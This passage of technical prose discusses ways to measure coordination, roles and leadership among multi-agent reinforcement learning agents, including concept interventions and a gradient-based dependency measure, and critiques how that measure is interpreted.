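$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose the evader goes left or right with equal probability and two pursuers both copy it. Each pursuer's move can then be predicted exactly from the other's, so their mutual information is 1 bit, even though neither responds to the other. Conditioning on the evader's move reduces this to zero. A measure of coordination therefore has to condition on everything that both agents can see, which is difficult when they act on images.

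Intervening in the agents' decisions avoids much of this problem. Grupen trained agents with a form of PPO whose networks first estimated concepts that people understand, such as which way a teammate was facing, and then chose an action from those estimates. After training, Grupen overwrote the estimates about the teammate. If performance dropped, the agent had been using that information; otherwise, it had been acting independently.

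In a cooking game, the drop was consistent in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a dish alone. In an easier kitchen, some pairs had learned to coordinate and others had not, but returns alone would not have separated them because both kinds could deliver dishes. Using estimates typical of normal play gave similar results, which suggests that the false estimates did not confuse the network simply by being unusual.

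The method also detected roles. In capture the flag, the red team's results improved suddenly at one point in training. Interventions then showed that one red agent relied on information about a blue attacker and the flag at its own base, while the other relied on both flags and both opponents. Grupen identified the first as a defender and the second as an attacker. The interventions show what information the agents used when they acted, but not how the roles arose. One agent might have learned to defend even if its teammate had followed a fixed attacking script, and only retraining could rule that out.

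Chen and colleagues looked for hierarchy instead of roles. Three agents, trained with MADDPG and so with centralised critics, pushed a box past obstacles to a target. To measure how strongly agent $i$ depends on agent $j$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much a small change in $j$'s state would change $i$'s action, written $|\nabla_{ij}|$. An agent's net dependency value is

$$D_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\left(|\nabla_{ji}|-|\nabla_{ij}|\right)$$

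If the other two agents respond to agent 1 with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and agent 1 responds to them with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, then $D_1=(0.6+0.5)-(0.2+0.1)=0.8$. Chen and colleagues call the agent with the highest $D$ the leader.

With the target at the top left, agent 1 led for the first 12 steps, while the team pushed the box straight up. Agent 2 led for the next 26 steps, as the box turned and passed between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again on the way to the target. With the target at the top right, agent 3 led the middle phase instead of agent 2. Across six seeds and three layouts, either the same agent led throughout or the lead passed between agents.

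The measure changes with the layout, which suggests that it tracks something real about the task. Calling the result a hierarchy is less well supported, because the procedure finds a hierarchy whenever two agents have different values. Three untrained networks with random weights would almost certainly pass this test. Comparing the spread of values before and after training would show how much of the inequality the agents had learned.

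A high value may not indicate leadership either. Agents lost 50 points for a collision, so they would also respond strongly to a teammate that was in their way. The measure cannot distinguish agents that follow a teammate from agents that steer around it.

The objective was also only partly joint. Each push earned 50 points, while moving the box directly to the top-left target earned about 83 points in total for progress, plus 1,000 on arrival. An agent could therefore earn as much from 20 steps of pushing as from the arrival reward. Some of the differences between agents may reflect which agent was best placed to collect the reward for pushing.

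Chen and colleagues attribute changes of leader partly to "effort", meaning that agents improve their policies through learning. But they recorded these changes while running networks that had already finished training. Only the positions of the agents and the box changed during the episode, and a fixed policy can respond more strongly to one teammate in a narrow passage and to another in the open.
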